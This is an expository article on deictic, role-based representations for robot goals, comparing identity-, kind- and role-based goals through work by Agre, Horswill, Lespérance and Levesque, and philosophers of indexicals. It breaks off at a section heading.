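# Deictic and indexical-functional representations for specifying robot goals

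## Naming an object, describing it, or giving it a role in a robot's goal

Whoever writes a robot's goal usually has to pick out the object it concerns. One way to do this is with deictic ("pointing") representation, also called indexical-functional representation. It represents things by their relation to the robot and to what the robot is currently doing, and has no names for individual objects. Agre and Chapman (1987) introduced the idea to artificial intelligence in *Pengi*, which describes a program that plays a video game.

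Take a robot arm at a table with a tray and six wooden blocks. Two of the blocks are green and look exactly alike, and the arm is pushing one of them. A person who wants a block on the tray can write the goal in three ways:

- ON(BLOCK-43, TRAY), where BLOCK-43 is the name of one particular block. This is an identity-based goal.
- There is an x such that BLOCK(x), GREEN(x) and ON(x, TRAY). This is a kind-based goal, and either green block satisfies it.
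- ON(the-block-I'm-pushing, TRAY). This is a role-based goal, about whichever block now stands in that relation to the robot.

If BLOCK-43 is the block in front of the gripper, one push onto the tray achieves all three goals. The same push no longer achieves all three if a person stops the arm, swaps the two green blocks while the camera is off, and starts the arm again. The arm is still as close to achieving the kind-based goal as before. The role-based goal now refers to the other block, because that is the one the arm is pushing. Under the identity-based goal, the arm is about to deliver the wrong block, and no new camera image will reveal the mistake.

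The goals also differ in what the robot has to sense. For the kind-based goal, it needs a camera and software that can tell green from other colours and blocks from other things. For the role-based goal, it has to detect that it is pushing something, perhaps from the force on its gripper, and where that thing is relative to the gripper, but it doesn't need to know the thing's colour or history. In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, Lespérance and Levesque (1990) made this point within a formal logic: a robot can act on an object without knowing which object it is or where it is on a map, if it knows the object's position relative to itself. The identity-based goal requires more than either, because when two blocks look alike, the robot needs a distinguishing mark on one of them or a reliable record of where each has been.

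### Names, and the work of keeping them attached

Most early robot planning referred to objects by name. A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to the goal, both described in formal logic. A typical description might include ON(BLOCK-43, TABLE). BLOCK-43 is a constant, a symbol that refers to the same object wherever it occurs, and the planner can reason with it without a camera. The planner's designers assumed that some other part of the system kept the symbol matched to the right physical block.

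According to the project report *Shakey the Robot*, Shakey, a wheeled robot built by the Californian research institute SRI, represented the world as a collection of logical statements about doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and itself. The system generated a name for each thing, such as o1 for a box, and a person could add a more readable one. Separate statements recorded o1's position in feet, its room, its shape, and the radius of a circle drawn around it for route planning.

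Whenever the robot moved, some of these statements became false. The routine that moved the robot had to update the robot's position, but the model might also contain a statement that the robot was next to some object, and that could now be false too. SRI therefore made the action routines responsible only for a fixed set of basic statements. Every other statement carried a list of the basic statements it depended on. When the system fetched such a statement, it checked the list and deleted the statement if any item was no longer in the model. "The robot is next to the box" was therefore derived from coordinates, whereas a deictic representation gives priority to such facts. The scheme dealt only with changes that the robot itself made. If a person had carried the box into another room, the entry for o1 would have stayed the same until the robot looked again and matched what it saw to the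 right name.

Grounding means connecting a symbol, such as a term in a goal, to something the robot can sense and act on. Roboticists call this anchoring when the symbol stands for a particular physical object. Any robot that reasons with symbols has to do anchoring, yet as late as 2000 Coradeschi and Saffiotti, in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, found no systematic study of the problem. Designers had solved it separately for each machine.

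A later survey, Coradeschi and Loutfi's *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, describes what a general solution involves. The system keeps a record for each object, called an "anchor", which at every moment holds a symbol such as cup-22, the latest set of measurements that seem to come from the object, and a best estimate of the object's properties. One procedure creates anchors for new objects, another searches for an object that fits a description, and a third updates each anchor from one camera image to the next. In one example, a robot with a camera and an electronic nose patrols corridors containing similar-looking green garbage cans. It smells each can once and stores the odour in the can's anchor, where it remains while the visual measurements come and go. If a can fails to appear where expected, its anchor loses "life" and eventually disappears. Coradeschi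 and Loutfi call this a simple solution to a difficult problem, since it is unclear in principle when a robot should discard an object's anchor.

People also find it hard to tell identical objects apart. In *Identifying Perceptually Indistinguishable Objects*, Santore and Shapiro (2004) distinguish recognizing what kind of thing an object is from identifying which individual it is. They asked people to count look-alike glasses and robots in a suite of rooms, or to follow one robot among several identical ones. Participants identified an object easily when they saw both objects at once, believed that its appearance was unique, knew that it could not move, or watched it without a break. But a false belief that an object looked unique led to mistakes. One participant was following a robot that turned into a room on the left. When an identical robot came out of a room on the right, the participant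 took it for the same one and wondered how it had got there. For two movable green blocks, only the last of these conditions, unbroken watching, lets an observer tell which block is which.

Identity-based goals remain difficult for current robots. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a text instruction into robot movements. Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, found that such a model treats "my cup" as "a cup". When the owner's object lay among two look-alikes of the same category, an unmodified model controlling a real robot arm selected the right one in 30.0% of trials, about as often as a random choice among the three would. Using a longer verbal description or a specially trained word for the object raised success only to between 40 and 45%.

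The remedy supplies the missing identity from outside the model. The owner provides about five photographs of the cup. Software finds every cup in view, compares each with the photographs, tints the best match red in the image, and changes the instruction to "the red cup". A tracker then keeps the tint on the same cup from frame to frame. Selection of the correct object rose to 80.0%, and success at picking it up and placing it rose from 18.8% to 58.8%. The method turns an identity-based goal into a kind-based one that the model can already handle, and leaves the matching and tracking to other programs. In about half of the failures on the real arm, the software had picked different objects in different camera views.

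### Roles, markers and bindings

Deictic representation is meant to avoid most of this work. *Situated Activity*, a set of course notes from Hampshire College, compares it with the conventional style, in which a program stores statements such as (at block-213 427 991), which gives a named block's coordinates. In the deictic style, the program has terms such as the-block-I'm-pushing and the-corridor-I'm-running-along.

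The hyphenated terms are both indexical and functional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* defines an indexical as an expression whose reference can shift from context to context. "I am hungry" is about John when John says it and about Mary when Mary says it. Similarly, the-block-I'm-pushing picks out different blocks for different robots, and for one robot at different times. A term is functional if it picks out a thing by its part in what the agent is doing, which in this case is being pushed. The two properties can occur separately. For example, "the block one metre to my left" is indexical but not functional, because it has no connection with any activity.

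A role is useful only once it is linked to an actual object, and the link at a given moment is called a binding. Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997), in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, explain bindings with an example from computer memory. A game program tracks the-bee-chasing-me. It stores the weight, speed and number of stripes of bee A in memory cells starting at address 0011, and those of bee B in cells starting at 1000. The label the-bee-chasing-me has a pointer, a single cell that contains an address. While bee A leads the chase, the pointer contains 0011. When bee B overtakes, the program changes it to 1000, and every rule about the-bee-chasing-me then applies to bee B. Without the pointer, the program would have to copy all of bee B's properties over bee A's. Ballard and colleagues propose that human gaze works in a similar way, with the outside world in place of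 the memory and the direction of the eyes in place of the address.

The corresponding device in a robot's visual system is a marker, a pointer that stays on one object or place and returns its features. Markers come from the theory of visual routines, which Ullman set out in *Visual Routines* (1983, republished 1984). In this theory, the visual system works out spatial relations by combining a small set of basic operations in sequence, including marking a location and shifting the focus of processing.

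A marker can make a momentary relation last. In *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2002) describe a simulated agent looking at a block, which is then the-block-that-I'm-looking-at. If the agent puts a marker on the block and looks elsewhere, the block becomes the-block-that-I-was-looking-at, and the agent can return to it. While the marker stays in place, it functions partly as a name, so the system has to keep it on the right block.

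### Some terms from reinforcement learning

Much of the experimental evidence on deictic representation comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The state is the condition of the world at a given step, such as where each block is and what the gripper holds. An action is something the program can do in that state, and a reward is a number it receives afterwards, such as 1 when a block reaches the tray and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state.

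The agent should prefer policies that bring reward soon as well as often. The usual measure is the discounted value, the expected sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ the reward after the one following, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third action adds 0.81. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the discounted value of taking that action now and following the policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs no plan, because in every state it can take the action with the highest Q-value.

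These methods make the Markov assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This can be true of the world but fail for the agent's observations, because under partial observability the current observation doesn't determine the state. For example, an agent that observes only the colour of the block it is looking at may see "red" in situations that require different actions, a problem called perceptual aliasing. Role-based descriptions often omit most of the scene, so they tend to cause partial observability.

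### A role in the goal, or a role in the description of the situation

A role can appear in the goal itself, as in ON(the-block-I'm-pushing, TRAY). Alternatively, the goal can refer to a kind of object or a named individual, and the role can appear only in the situation description that the agent uses to choose its actions. Much of the evidence on deictic representation concerns this second use of roles.

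In an experiment by Finney and colleagues, simulated agents had to learn to pick up a green block after removing any blocks on top of it. The reward came when a green block was in the hand, so the goal specified a kind of block. Some agents received a description in terms of roles. They observed the block they were looking at, and their pick-up action applied to that block. Another agent received a name, colour and location for every block, and had a separate pick-up action for each name. Since all the agents worked for the same reward, comparing them can show whether roles make the task easier or harder to learn, but not whether a person who writes a role into a goal will get the right block onto the tray.

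Deictic representations can also fail differently when they describe the situation than when they specify the goal. If a robot's description of the situation depends on where it looks, looking at the wrong object may lead to a bad action, but the goal stays the same. If the goal itself is "the block I am looking at is on the tray", the robot can achieve it by looking at a block that is already on the tray.

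Proposals to put roles into goals are rarer. Rhodes (1995) made one in *Pronomes in Behavior Nets*. In a behavior network, many small modules, each with its own preconditions and expected effects, compete to control the robot. The modules have no variables. A purely role-based module such as "get nearest object" is enough if any object will do, but a robot with 50 different tools has to get the hammer for a nail and the screwdriver for a screw. Giving each tool its own modules for finding it, coming within reach and grasping it would take 150 modules. Rhodes added a slot that holds whichever tool the robot is attending to, so the same three modules work for every tool. Another 50 modules each direct attention to one tool, for a total of 53.

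The same device yields a role-based goal. For a robot librarian, Rhodes suggests the goal attended-person-have-attended-object, meaning that the person the robot is attending to should have the object it is attending to. The robot could satisfy this condition alone by attending to any reader who already had a book, and to that book. Rhodes therefore has each request create a module that directs attention to the requested book and the requester, and the full goal requires the robot to attend to them first. The final condition is role-based, but the whole request concerns one particular book and one particular person, and the robot still has to tell them apart from others.

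In recent robotics, "deictic" often refers to a gesture by the user. In *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), a person clicks on objects in the robot's camera image. For "put the green tea on the tray", the bottle is the target and the tray is the goal. In "put the tea next to this on the tray", the clicked bottle is a reference, used only to locate another one. These are roles in the task the person has in mind. The neural network receives the clicked regions without role labels, as identical red boxes in one version and merged into a single mask in another, and has to infer from the instruction and the scene which object to lift. After the click, a tracker follows the bottle from frame to frame. The click is meant to stay with the bottle the person chose, whereas the-block-I'm-pushing refers to whichever block the arm is pushing at the time.

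## The theoretical case for roles over names

Philip Agre set out the theory behind Pengi in 1988 and returned to it in a 1997 book. Planning research at the time judged a representation by whether it matched the world, so a stored statement such as ON(BLOCK-43, TABLE) was good if block 43 was on the table. Agre objected that a robot can store a true statement about a block and still have no way of getting its gripper onto that block. He wanted a theory of how an agent stays in contact with a thing while using it. In the book's chapter *Representation and indexicality*, he wrote that a person who picks up a cup does more than extend a forearm and adjust some fingers. An observer can describe those movements economically only in relation to the cup and the ways people use cups.

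### Entities and aspects

Agre used the word "entity" for a role that objects can fill, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. In this name, "I" is the indexical element, "drinking" is the functional one, and "cup" gives the part the thing plays in the activity. An entity need not be a physical object; one of Pengi's is the-direction-I-am-headed-in. An "aspect" is a condition the agent registers about one or more entities, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty.

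The hyphenated names are for the designer's convenience, and the agent's machinery contains no such phrases. Agre therefore warned against treating an entity as a definite description, a phrase like "the tallest man in the room" that picks out whoever fits the words. A certain cup is the-cup-I-am-drinking-from because of a continuing causal relation between the agent and the cup, which consists of the agent's habits, the cup's properties and the layout of the surroundings.

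His main example is drinking tea at his desk. He had three identical green mugs in his office, and the one in use stood on a coaster a little to his left. He looked at it as he reached for it, drank, and put it back in the same place. In a longer routine, he took the mug to the kitchen for more tea or for washing, then left it on its coaster or upside down on a towel overnight. These habits kept him connected to one of the three mugs. He could also have recognized a mug as his by its colour and shape, but its appearance did not make it the one he was drinking from.

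The activity involves other entities, such as the tea, the coaster, the mug's handle and the hand that lifts it. Agre compared the set to a "frame", Marvin Minsky's term for a stored outline of a typical situation with slots for its participants. An ordinary database could hold a record for each of a hundred birthday parties, with slots for the cake and the presents, but the records would not describe the agent's relation to each party. The deictic frame has slots only for the party the agent is attending, its cake and its presents.

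Agre also required entities and aspects to be operational. To register that its cup is empty, a robot must track, at the appropriate times, whether the cup is empty. The same requirement applies to goals. In ON(the-cup-I-am-filling, TRAY), the term the-cup-I-am-filling has no connection to the world until the robot has a routine that finds the cup and keeps track of it.

### What perception has to keep track of

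The theory yields three arguments that roles are easier to ground than names. The most direct concerns identity. Agre complained about plans in which MOVE(BLOCK-A, BLOCK-B) is a basic action. This works in a simulation because the simulated table and the planner share the same symbols. With a real table, the robot has to turn camera images into names and names into arm movements, which can take investigation. For example, a person may have to hold each of two screwdrivers next to a screw to find out which one is magnetized.

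Knowing which individual object is present is often useless. If someone finishes the corn flakes at night and opens a new box, a system with names has to establish that the box on the breakfast table is now CFB-137, not CFB-136, although this makes no difference to breakfast. A robot picking screws out of a tin would need a new name for every screw.

Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, examined the same issue in Toast, a program that cooks in a simulated kitchen. They rejected giving each egg its own logical constant, because the visual system would already have to be looking at an egg whenever that egg changed. Toast uses conventions instead. In one version, eggs being cooked are on the counter or in the frying pan and idle eggs are in the refrigerator, so any egg the program finds when it faces its workspace and searches is one it is cooking.

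This argument shows only that roles change the work of perception, not that they remove it. Agre wrote that maintaining the relation to a cup can take any amount of effort. At a formal dinner, people may have to reason or negotiate about whose water glass is whose, and in a bar somebody has to remember which glass was whose after the next round. Agre and Horswill found that the direction of gaze is enough to pick out an egg only while the agent works on that egg alone. If the agent has to look away and return to the same egg, it needs some further convention. They noted that returning to the same egg is sometimes unnecessary. A cook making three fried eggs who loses track just before breaking the second can break the third instead and get to the second later.

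The saving is therefore large when the objects are interchangeable or when the layout of the workplace keeps them apart. It disappears when one individual matters for a reason the robot can't see, for example if one bee in Pengi's game is more dangerous than the others.

### What carries over from one cup to the next

The second argument is about learning. Suppose that on Monday a robot learns to refill an empty cup, and that its records call the cup CUP-37. On Tuesday it is using CUP-38. In the conventional approach, the robot generalizes Monday's lesson by replacing the constant with a variable:

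for every x, if CUP(x), USING(robot, x) and EMPTY(x), then refill x.

To apply the rule on Tuesday, the robot has to name the new cup and record that it is a cup, that it is empty and that the robot is using it. It then has to match these statements against the rule. Agre pointed out that matching is simple only because something else has already described the scene in the terms the rule uses.

In a deictic system, Monday's lesson has the form "when the-cup-I-am-using-is-empty, refill it". It applies on Tuesday without substitution, because nothing in it referred to Monday's cup. Agre called this passive transfer. The agent's representation never distinguished the two cups, so the agent doesn't need to notice that they are similar and extend the lesson from one to the other.

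Agre and Horswill gave a formal version of this idea. They started with an imaginary kitchen that contains one egg, and a policy p that cooks it. The real kitchen has many eggs. A binding, written π, takes a description of the whole kitchen and returns the state of one chosen egg. A further function, A_π, turns an action in the one-egg kitchen into the same action on the chosen egg. The policy for the real kitchen is then

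p_π = A_π ∘ p ∘ π,

where the small circles mean that the functions apply in turn, starting from the right. The robot finds the state of the chosen egg, asks p what to do with an egg in that state, and does it to that egg. Agre and Horswill proved that if p succeeds in the one-egg kitchen from a given state, p_π makes some egg in the real kitchen reach the goal whenever the chosen egg is in that state.

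The proof assumes that whichever egg the robot chooses, the kitchen behaves as if that egg were the only one. This is reasonable for eggs in a box but false for stacked blocks, because a robot can't lift a block from the bottom of a stack as it would lift one standing alone. The designer then has to add another role, such as the-block-on-top-of-the-block-I-want, and a policy that takes both roles into account.

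The same property that makes passive transfer easy also causes mistakes. If CUP-38 has a crack and no aspect registers cracks, the robot will pour tea into it. Knowledge can also fail to transfer between two roles that the same object fills. Agre described a friend who used to go to the office water cooler to drink when he was thirsty and to wet his nose when it was dry. After someone moved the cooler, he went straight to the new place when he was thirsty, but for a couple of weeks he kept going to the old place when his nose was dry. A system with one name for the cooler would have needed to correct its location only once. This is a single anecdote about a person, but it illustrates what a purely role-based memory would do.

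### How the description grows

The third argument is that a role-based description grows with the complexity of the task, while a description with names grows with the number of objects. The egg kitchen makes the difference easy to calculate. In Agre and Horswill's example, an egg is fresh, broken, beaten, cooked or burnt, which gives five states. With names for a dozen eggs, the number of possible states of the kitchen is

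5¹² = 244,140,625.

If the robot can break, beat or heat each of 12 named eggs, it has 36 actions. A learner that stores a Q-value for every state-action pair then needs about 8.8 billion entries. With the single role the-egg-I-am-cooking, there are only five states and three actions, so the learner needs 15 entries regardless of the number of eggs. Adding a role for a second egg raises this to 25 states and six actions, or 150 entries.

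These figures combine two different reductions. The first comes from giving up the names. If the robot tracks all twelve eggs but records only how many are fresh, how many are broken, and so on, 244 million states become 1,820, and the robot loses nothing it needs if the eggs really are interchangeable. The second reduction, from 1,820 states to five, requires the robot to ignore eleven of the eggs, which can do harm because one of them may be burning in another pan. Much of the later trouble with role-based learners comes from this second reduction.

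Names are also less of a disadvantage for some systems than the figures suggest. A planner that stores facts can describe a dozen eggs with a dozen statements, without listing every possible state of the kitchen. The explosion in the number of states affects learners that treat each complete state as a separate case. The role-based system still has to search among the eggs for one that fills the role, and the 15 entries don't include that work.

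The rule for choosing the egg also matters. Agre and Horswill considered a robot that always works on the leftmost egg that still needs cooking. When that egg is done, the role passes to the next one, until the whole supply is cooked. If the robot chose uncooked eggs in no fixed order, it could keep starting new eggs without finishing any. Even under the leftmost rule, a finished egg never fills the role, so a robot that tested the goal "the egg I am cooking is cooked" would always find it false, however many eggs it had cooked. Agre and Horswill's proof avoids this problem because it uses the role only to choose actions, while its goal is kind-based and requires only that some egg be cooked.

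### When the robot's senses change

The difference in grounding is clearest when someone replaces a sensor. If the owner of a tea-making robot replaces its colour camera with a depth sensor, which registers shape but not colour, the text of the goal can stay the same, whether it is ON(CUP-37, TRAY) or ON(the-cup-I-am-filling, TRAY). But how the robot connects the goal's terms to objects has to change.

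If the goal uses a name, somebody has to rebuild the link between the name and what the robot perceives. If the robot used to recognize CUP-37 by its green glaze, the stored colour is now useless, and the record of the cup's movements has a gap from when the robot had no working sensor. The robot needs a new distinguishing feature for every named cup. If all the cups have the same shape, the depth sensor can't supply one, and a person will have to point out CUP-37 again and keep it apart from the rest.

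If a goal refers to a role, the designer has to rebuild the routine that finds and tracks whatever fills that role. A routine that looked for a green thing under the spout might now look for a hollow cylinder there. The designer does this once for each role, and the robot can then find the cup without knowing its history. The designer also has to replace the detectors for conditions such as "full", whether goals use roles or names.

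A role keeps this advantage only while the robot can still detect the relation that defines it. The-cup-the-guest-touched-this-morning is also a role, but once the guest has gone, it depends on a record of the past, just as CUP-37 does.

### The objection that entities are just variables

The entity the-cup-I-am-drinking-from relates the agent to a thing outside the agent, while a variable and its value are both inside the machine. A programmer might still see the entity as a variable whose value is CUP-37 on Monday and CUP-38 on Tuesday. Agre answered that people could call it one, but only by using the word so broadly that it would be nearly useless.

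The distinction is easier to see in a program that does use variables. *Representing Inferences and their Lexicalization* (2021) describes a language-processing system with "indexical functional variables" modelled on Pengi's entities, and reuses the example of the three cups. The designers write each action once, in terms of a variable whose value changes with the situation. This preserves the economy that Agre wanted. But the situation here is the system's own interpretation of a text, so the program already contains the values. A robot has to obtain them from a room, and Agre's theory is mainly about how it does that.

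His second reason for avoiding variables was that he wanted Pengi to make decisions with a fixed circuit, and fixed circuits handle variables badly. A circuit could have a separate unit for every pairing of a variable with a possible value, but the number of possible values may be unlimited. A role needs only wires that carry its aspects, whichever object currently fills it.

The drawback of Agre's scheme is that a fact about empty cups in general has to be built in separately for each role. Nothing inside the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty marks it as being about the same cup as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-within-reach, and it shares no part with the-cup-I-am-washing-is-empty. Agre allowed that other designers might give entities and aspects an internal structure if that turned out to solve any problems. The objection has some force as a point about notation but much less as a point about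 grounding, since calling the cup a variable doesn't help the robot find it.

### Logic with a term for the robot itself

Another objection is that ordinary first-order logic can express the same thing with a constant, "I", that stands for the robot. The cup then becomes "the x such that x is a cup and I am drinking from x". Agre accepted this but replied that expressing it was never the difficulty. The formula does not specify how the robot finds x or stays in contact with it.

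Lespérance and Levesque's logic has the terms *self* and *now*, and *here* stands for the position of *self*. They evaluate each sentence relative to a possible world, an agent and a time. An agent knows something if it is true at every combination of world, agent and time that the agent can't rule out. An agent can therefore be uncertain about who it is or what time it is, as well as about the state of the world.

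They applied the logic to an idealized robot on a grid that can pick up an object from the square it is on. Suppose that the robot is at position p, knows that there is an object at p, and knows that its gripper is empty. It may still be unable to get hold of an object by doing the pick-up action, because it may not know that it is at p. Now suppose that it knows instead that

there is an x such that OBJECT(x) and POS(x) = here,

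and again that its gripper is empty. Lespérance and Levesque proved that it can then get hold of an object, even if it has no idea where on the grid it is. Replacing p with *here* thus changes what the robot is able to do. Agre's complaint still applies to the treatment of perception, which enters the logic as an assumption. One axiom states that after a sensing action the robot knows whether there is an object on its square. How a camera would establish this is left to the engineer.

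The same work exposes a difficulty for role-based goals. The proof guarantees that the robot will be holding some object, but not necessarily the one that was on its square beforehand. Lespérance and Levesque specify the right object by referring to the past, so the robot doesn't need to know which object it is. The robot must hold an object that was where the robot was before the pick-up it has just done. The goal ON(the-block-I'm-pushing, TRAY) needs a similar reference to the past. Once the block is on the tray and the arm has withdrawn, the robot is no longer pushing anything, so the term refers to nothing when the goal should count as achieved.

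Some approaches compromise between Agre's position and standard logic. In *Making the Situation Calculus Indexical* (1989), Subramanian and Woodfill modified the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about change in which situations are objects and each action leads from one situation to another. According to Lespérance and Levesque, the modification simply added indexical entities to the things the logic can describe. A planner of this kind could reason about the-block-I'm-pushing step by step in the usual way, even though the term could refer to different blocks in different situations.

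Lespérance and Levesque wrote that their logic, unlike Subramanian and Woodfill's, can relate indexical knowledge to absolute knowledge, and they saw this as an advantage when a robot uses a map. A robot may know from a map that the only object of a certain shape is at position p. If it then senses an object of that shape on its own square, it can conclude that *here* is p and use the map to plan a route. *The Situation Calculus with Sensing and Indexical Knowledge* (Scherl, Levesque and Lespérance, 1995) later combined the two lines of work.

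A different compromise keeps variables but restricts what they can refer to. In *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (2011), each rule about the effects of an action can include a list of deictic references, such as "the block on top of the block I touched". The program starts with the objects that the action mentions and resolves the references in order. If any reference doesn't pick out exactly one object, the rule doesn't apply. For example, a rule about "the red block on the table" doesn't apply when there are two red blocks on the table, whereas a less careful program might pick one arbitrarily. This is useful for specifying a robot's goals because the program can detect when a description is ambiguous.

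### Whether action requires indexical thought

Philosophers have had a related dispute about people. In a 1979 article, John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack. He circled the counter until he realized that he was that shopper. Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?*, quotes this case and another of Perry's, in which a professor knows that a meeting starts at noon but sits in his office until he realizes that it starts *now*. Perry concluded that no name or description can replace "I" or "now" in such beliefs. If he had forgotten that he was John Perry, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and kept walking.

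If Perry is right, a robot needs more than names to act. The goal "ROBOT-7 is out of the doorway" will have no effect on ROBOT-7 unless something connects that name to its own wheels. Perry's argument supports the indexical half of Agre's theory but not the functional half, since "I", "here" and "now" don't depend on what the agent is doing.

Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, agrees that a special kind of thought about oneself is essential for action, but denies that it is indexical. One of her arguments uses a postcard from Barcelona, signed by Alvin, that says "I am leaving for a few days ...". The reader knows that Alvin wrote the "I" and that she is holding the card, but these relations together don't tell her where Alvin is or how to reach him. Conversely, many of the relations that matter for action, such as an object's weight compared with the agent's strength, have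 nothing to do with indexicals. In Millikan's view, a person has an inner name for herself that connects to her abilities differently from other names. Millikan writes her own as "@RM". Its special status comes from what it does in her mind, not from a reference that shifts with context.

Ball objects that indexical thoughts don't fit a mind that works by computation. To reason, such a mind has to detect when two symbols are of the same type. Suppose it has a mental "that", and thinks "that is a cat" while looking at one animal and "that is a dog" while looking at another. If both occurrences of "that" count as the same symbol, it will infer that something is both a cat and a dog. If they count as different symbols, Ball sees no good reason to regard them as one indexical, any more than "Anna" and "Bill".

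Deictic representation faces the first half of this dilemma. A robot might store "the-cup-I-am-using is cracked" on Monday and "the-cup-I-am-using is full" on Tuesday, about a different cup, and conclude that one cup is both cracked and full. Pengi's decision-making circuit can't make this mistake, because it stores nothing from one moment to the next. To avoid it, a robot with a memory must delete or relabel its stored aspects whenever the role passes to another object. It must therefore notice the change, which requires some of the attention to identity that roles were supposed to make unnecessary.

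In *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical*, Teller tries to settle the matter by designing imaginary robots. They are different colours and move on a grid of lettered and numbered squares, with mirrors on all sides so that every robot can see them all, including itself. Instructions such as "Red robot: move to B5" appear on a message board. In one version, each robot has a register containing the name of its own colour, and obeys an instruction only if the colours match. In the other, a robot has no such register, so it stamps its feet, looks in the mirrors to see what colour the stamping robot is, and compares that colour with the instruction. This test works because only one robot moves at a time.

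The robots can also handle Perry's supermarket example without storing any sentence that contains "I" or "that". When the board shows that the red robot is trailing sugar, the red robot runs the same test and patches its bag. To reach the green robot, it reads that the green robot is at F11 and the robot with the stamping feet is at B5, then computes a path of six squares forward and four to the right.

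Teller's example refutes the claim that an agent can't possibly act without indexical sentences, which is all he meant it to do. It doesn't show that an agent can do without the relation that Agre described. The stamping test works because the module that gives the order is wired to the feet that move, and this wiring is a causal relation between the robot and its own body. The design also depends on unique colours. If two of the robots were red, both would obey every instruction to the red robot. For robot goals, the dispute is therefore mostly about whether to write the indexical part into the goal or leave it to the machinery that interprets the goal.

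In *Now*, Ismail argues that "I" in an agent's private language isn't indexical, because it always refers to the same agent. The reference of "now" does change, and he moves it out of the language in which the agent reasons and into a lower layer that handles perception and movement. He also distinguishes "now" in "It is now raining", where it refers to the time of speaking, from "now" in a note on a door that reads "I am not in now", where it refers to whatever time someone reads the note. In an instruction to leave the building if the fire alarm is sounding now, the word has to work as it does in the note.

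Role terms in a goal allow the same two readings, and the first is the usual one in ordinary speech. As Perry explains in *Indexicals and Demonstratives* (1997), someone who points and says "I live in that house" has made a statement about one particular house, and the pointing only picks it out. By that standard, ON(the-block-I'm-pushing, TRAY) is about the block that the arm was pushing when the person gave the goal, even if another block has since replaced it. Agre's entities follow the second reading, like the note on the door, so the same term would refer to whichever block the arm is pushing at the time.

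## Which object a role picks out: analysis of the ambiguous cases

Whether a role keeps its first object or passes to the next one is only one of the things a role-based goal can leave open. The others are easier to see if a role is written as a rule. Let w be the state of the world, d the robot's attention (where it is looking and where it has put its markers) and t the time. A role R is then a function, and

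R(w, d, t)

is the set of objects that fill the role at time t. The set for the-block-I'm-looking-at changes when d changes. The set for the-block-I'm-pushing changes when the arm makes contact with something else, which is a change in w.

A role-based goal works as intended if exactly one object fits the role and the person who wrote the goal had that object in mind. Otherwise the reference is ambiguous. Better sensors don't always resolve the ambiguity, because a robot that knew the position of everything in the room could still be unsure which block a person meant. A robot that can't tell two situations apart has a different problem, because it is unsure which situation w it is in.

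### Several objects fit, or none

Suppose that two blocks stand side by side and the arm pushes both. The set then has two members, and ON(the-block-I'm-pushing, TRAY) could mean any of the following:

- At least one object in the set is on the tray.
- Every object in the set is on the tray.
- The set contains exactly one object, and that object is on the tray.

If one block reaches the tray and the other gets stuck, the robot has achieved only the "at least one" version of the goal. The "every" version goes wrong when the arm isn't pushing anything. In logic, a statement about every member of an empty set is true, so the robot could achieve this goal by lifting its gripper off the blocks. The "exactly one" version is safer because the program can count the candidates and stop if there are none or more than one.

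What the robot should do next depends on why the count is wrong. Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues analyzed the possibilities for a mobile robot searching for gas bottles in *Have another look*. They distinguished indefinite descriptions, such as "a green bottle", from definite ones, such as "the bottle I saw before". They also distinguished complete matches from partial ones, in which the properties the robot can see fit the description but at least one other is still out of sight.

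If nothing matches the description, the robot searches. In one example, it has already looked from one of four places in a room. Its planner treats the other three as fully possible viewpoints, gives a lower degree of possibility to the bottle being nowhere around, and plans a route. If a bottle matches partially, the robot drives around it to look for the missing property, such as a mark on the far side. If several bottles completely match an indefinite description, the robot can take any of them. If several completely match a definite description, the problem is serious because the robot has no missing property left to look for. Broxvall and colleagues concluded that someone has to make the description more precise, but left open how. Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues (2005), in *Recovery Planning for Ambiguous Cases in Perceptual Anchoring*, later used a robot with an electronic nose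 as well as a camera. Smell can distinguish objects that look alike but smell different, but not objects that are alike in every respect the robot can measure.

### The object changes in mid-task

Sometimes the designer wants a role to switch to a new object. When one bee overtakes another, the-bee-chasing-me should pass to the new leader, since that is the bee to avoid. But if a robot is carrying a guest's cup and somebody swaps it for another, the-cup-I'm-carrying also passes to the new cup, even though the guest may want the original.

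Agre and Horswill showed that the change is harmless under their leftmost-egg rule. Eggs never return to an earlier state, so the role never returns to a finished egg, and it moves to another egg only when the current one is done. The argument assumes a single cook. If a second cook puts a fresh egg down on the left, the role switches to that egg and the half-beaten one has to wait. If the second cook keeps doing this, the first egg may never get cooked.

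### One object fills two roles

Agre was drinking coffee and reading a newspaper at an outdoor café when a breeze lifted the corner of the paper. He looked around for a weight and put his coffee mug on it. When he later picked up the mug to drink, the paper started to blow away again. The mug was both the-cup-I-am-drinking-from and the paperweight, and its first role gave him no reason to leave it in place.

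He thought that people make such mistakes by default when one object fills two roles, but that they can learn to avoid them. After an experience like this, a person might begin to register that the cup and the paperweight are the same object, and either coordinate the two uses or find another weight.

In Agre and Horswill's mathematics, two bindings are independent if they pick out entirely different objects. An agent that alternates between two tasks will complete both if the bindings are independent, each task would succeed alone, and neither has to wait forever for its turn. When the mug fills both roles, the bindings aren't independent, and each sip removes the paperweight. A planner that used the name MUG-1 in both goals could find the conflict by comparing symbols. A role-based robot has to check whether its two roles pick out the same object, for example by comparing their positions.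 It only has to judge identity at a single moment, so it doesn't need a history of the mug.

### The robot achieves the goal by looking elsewhere

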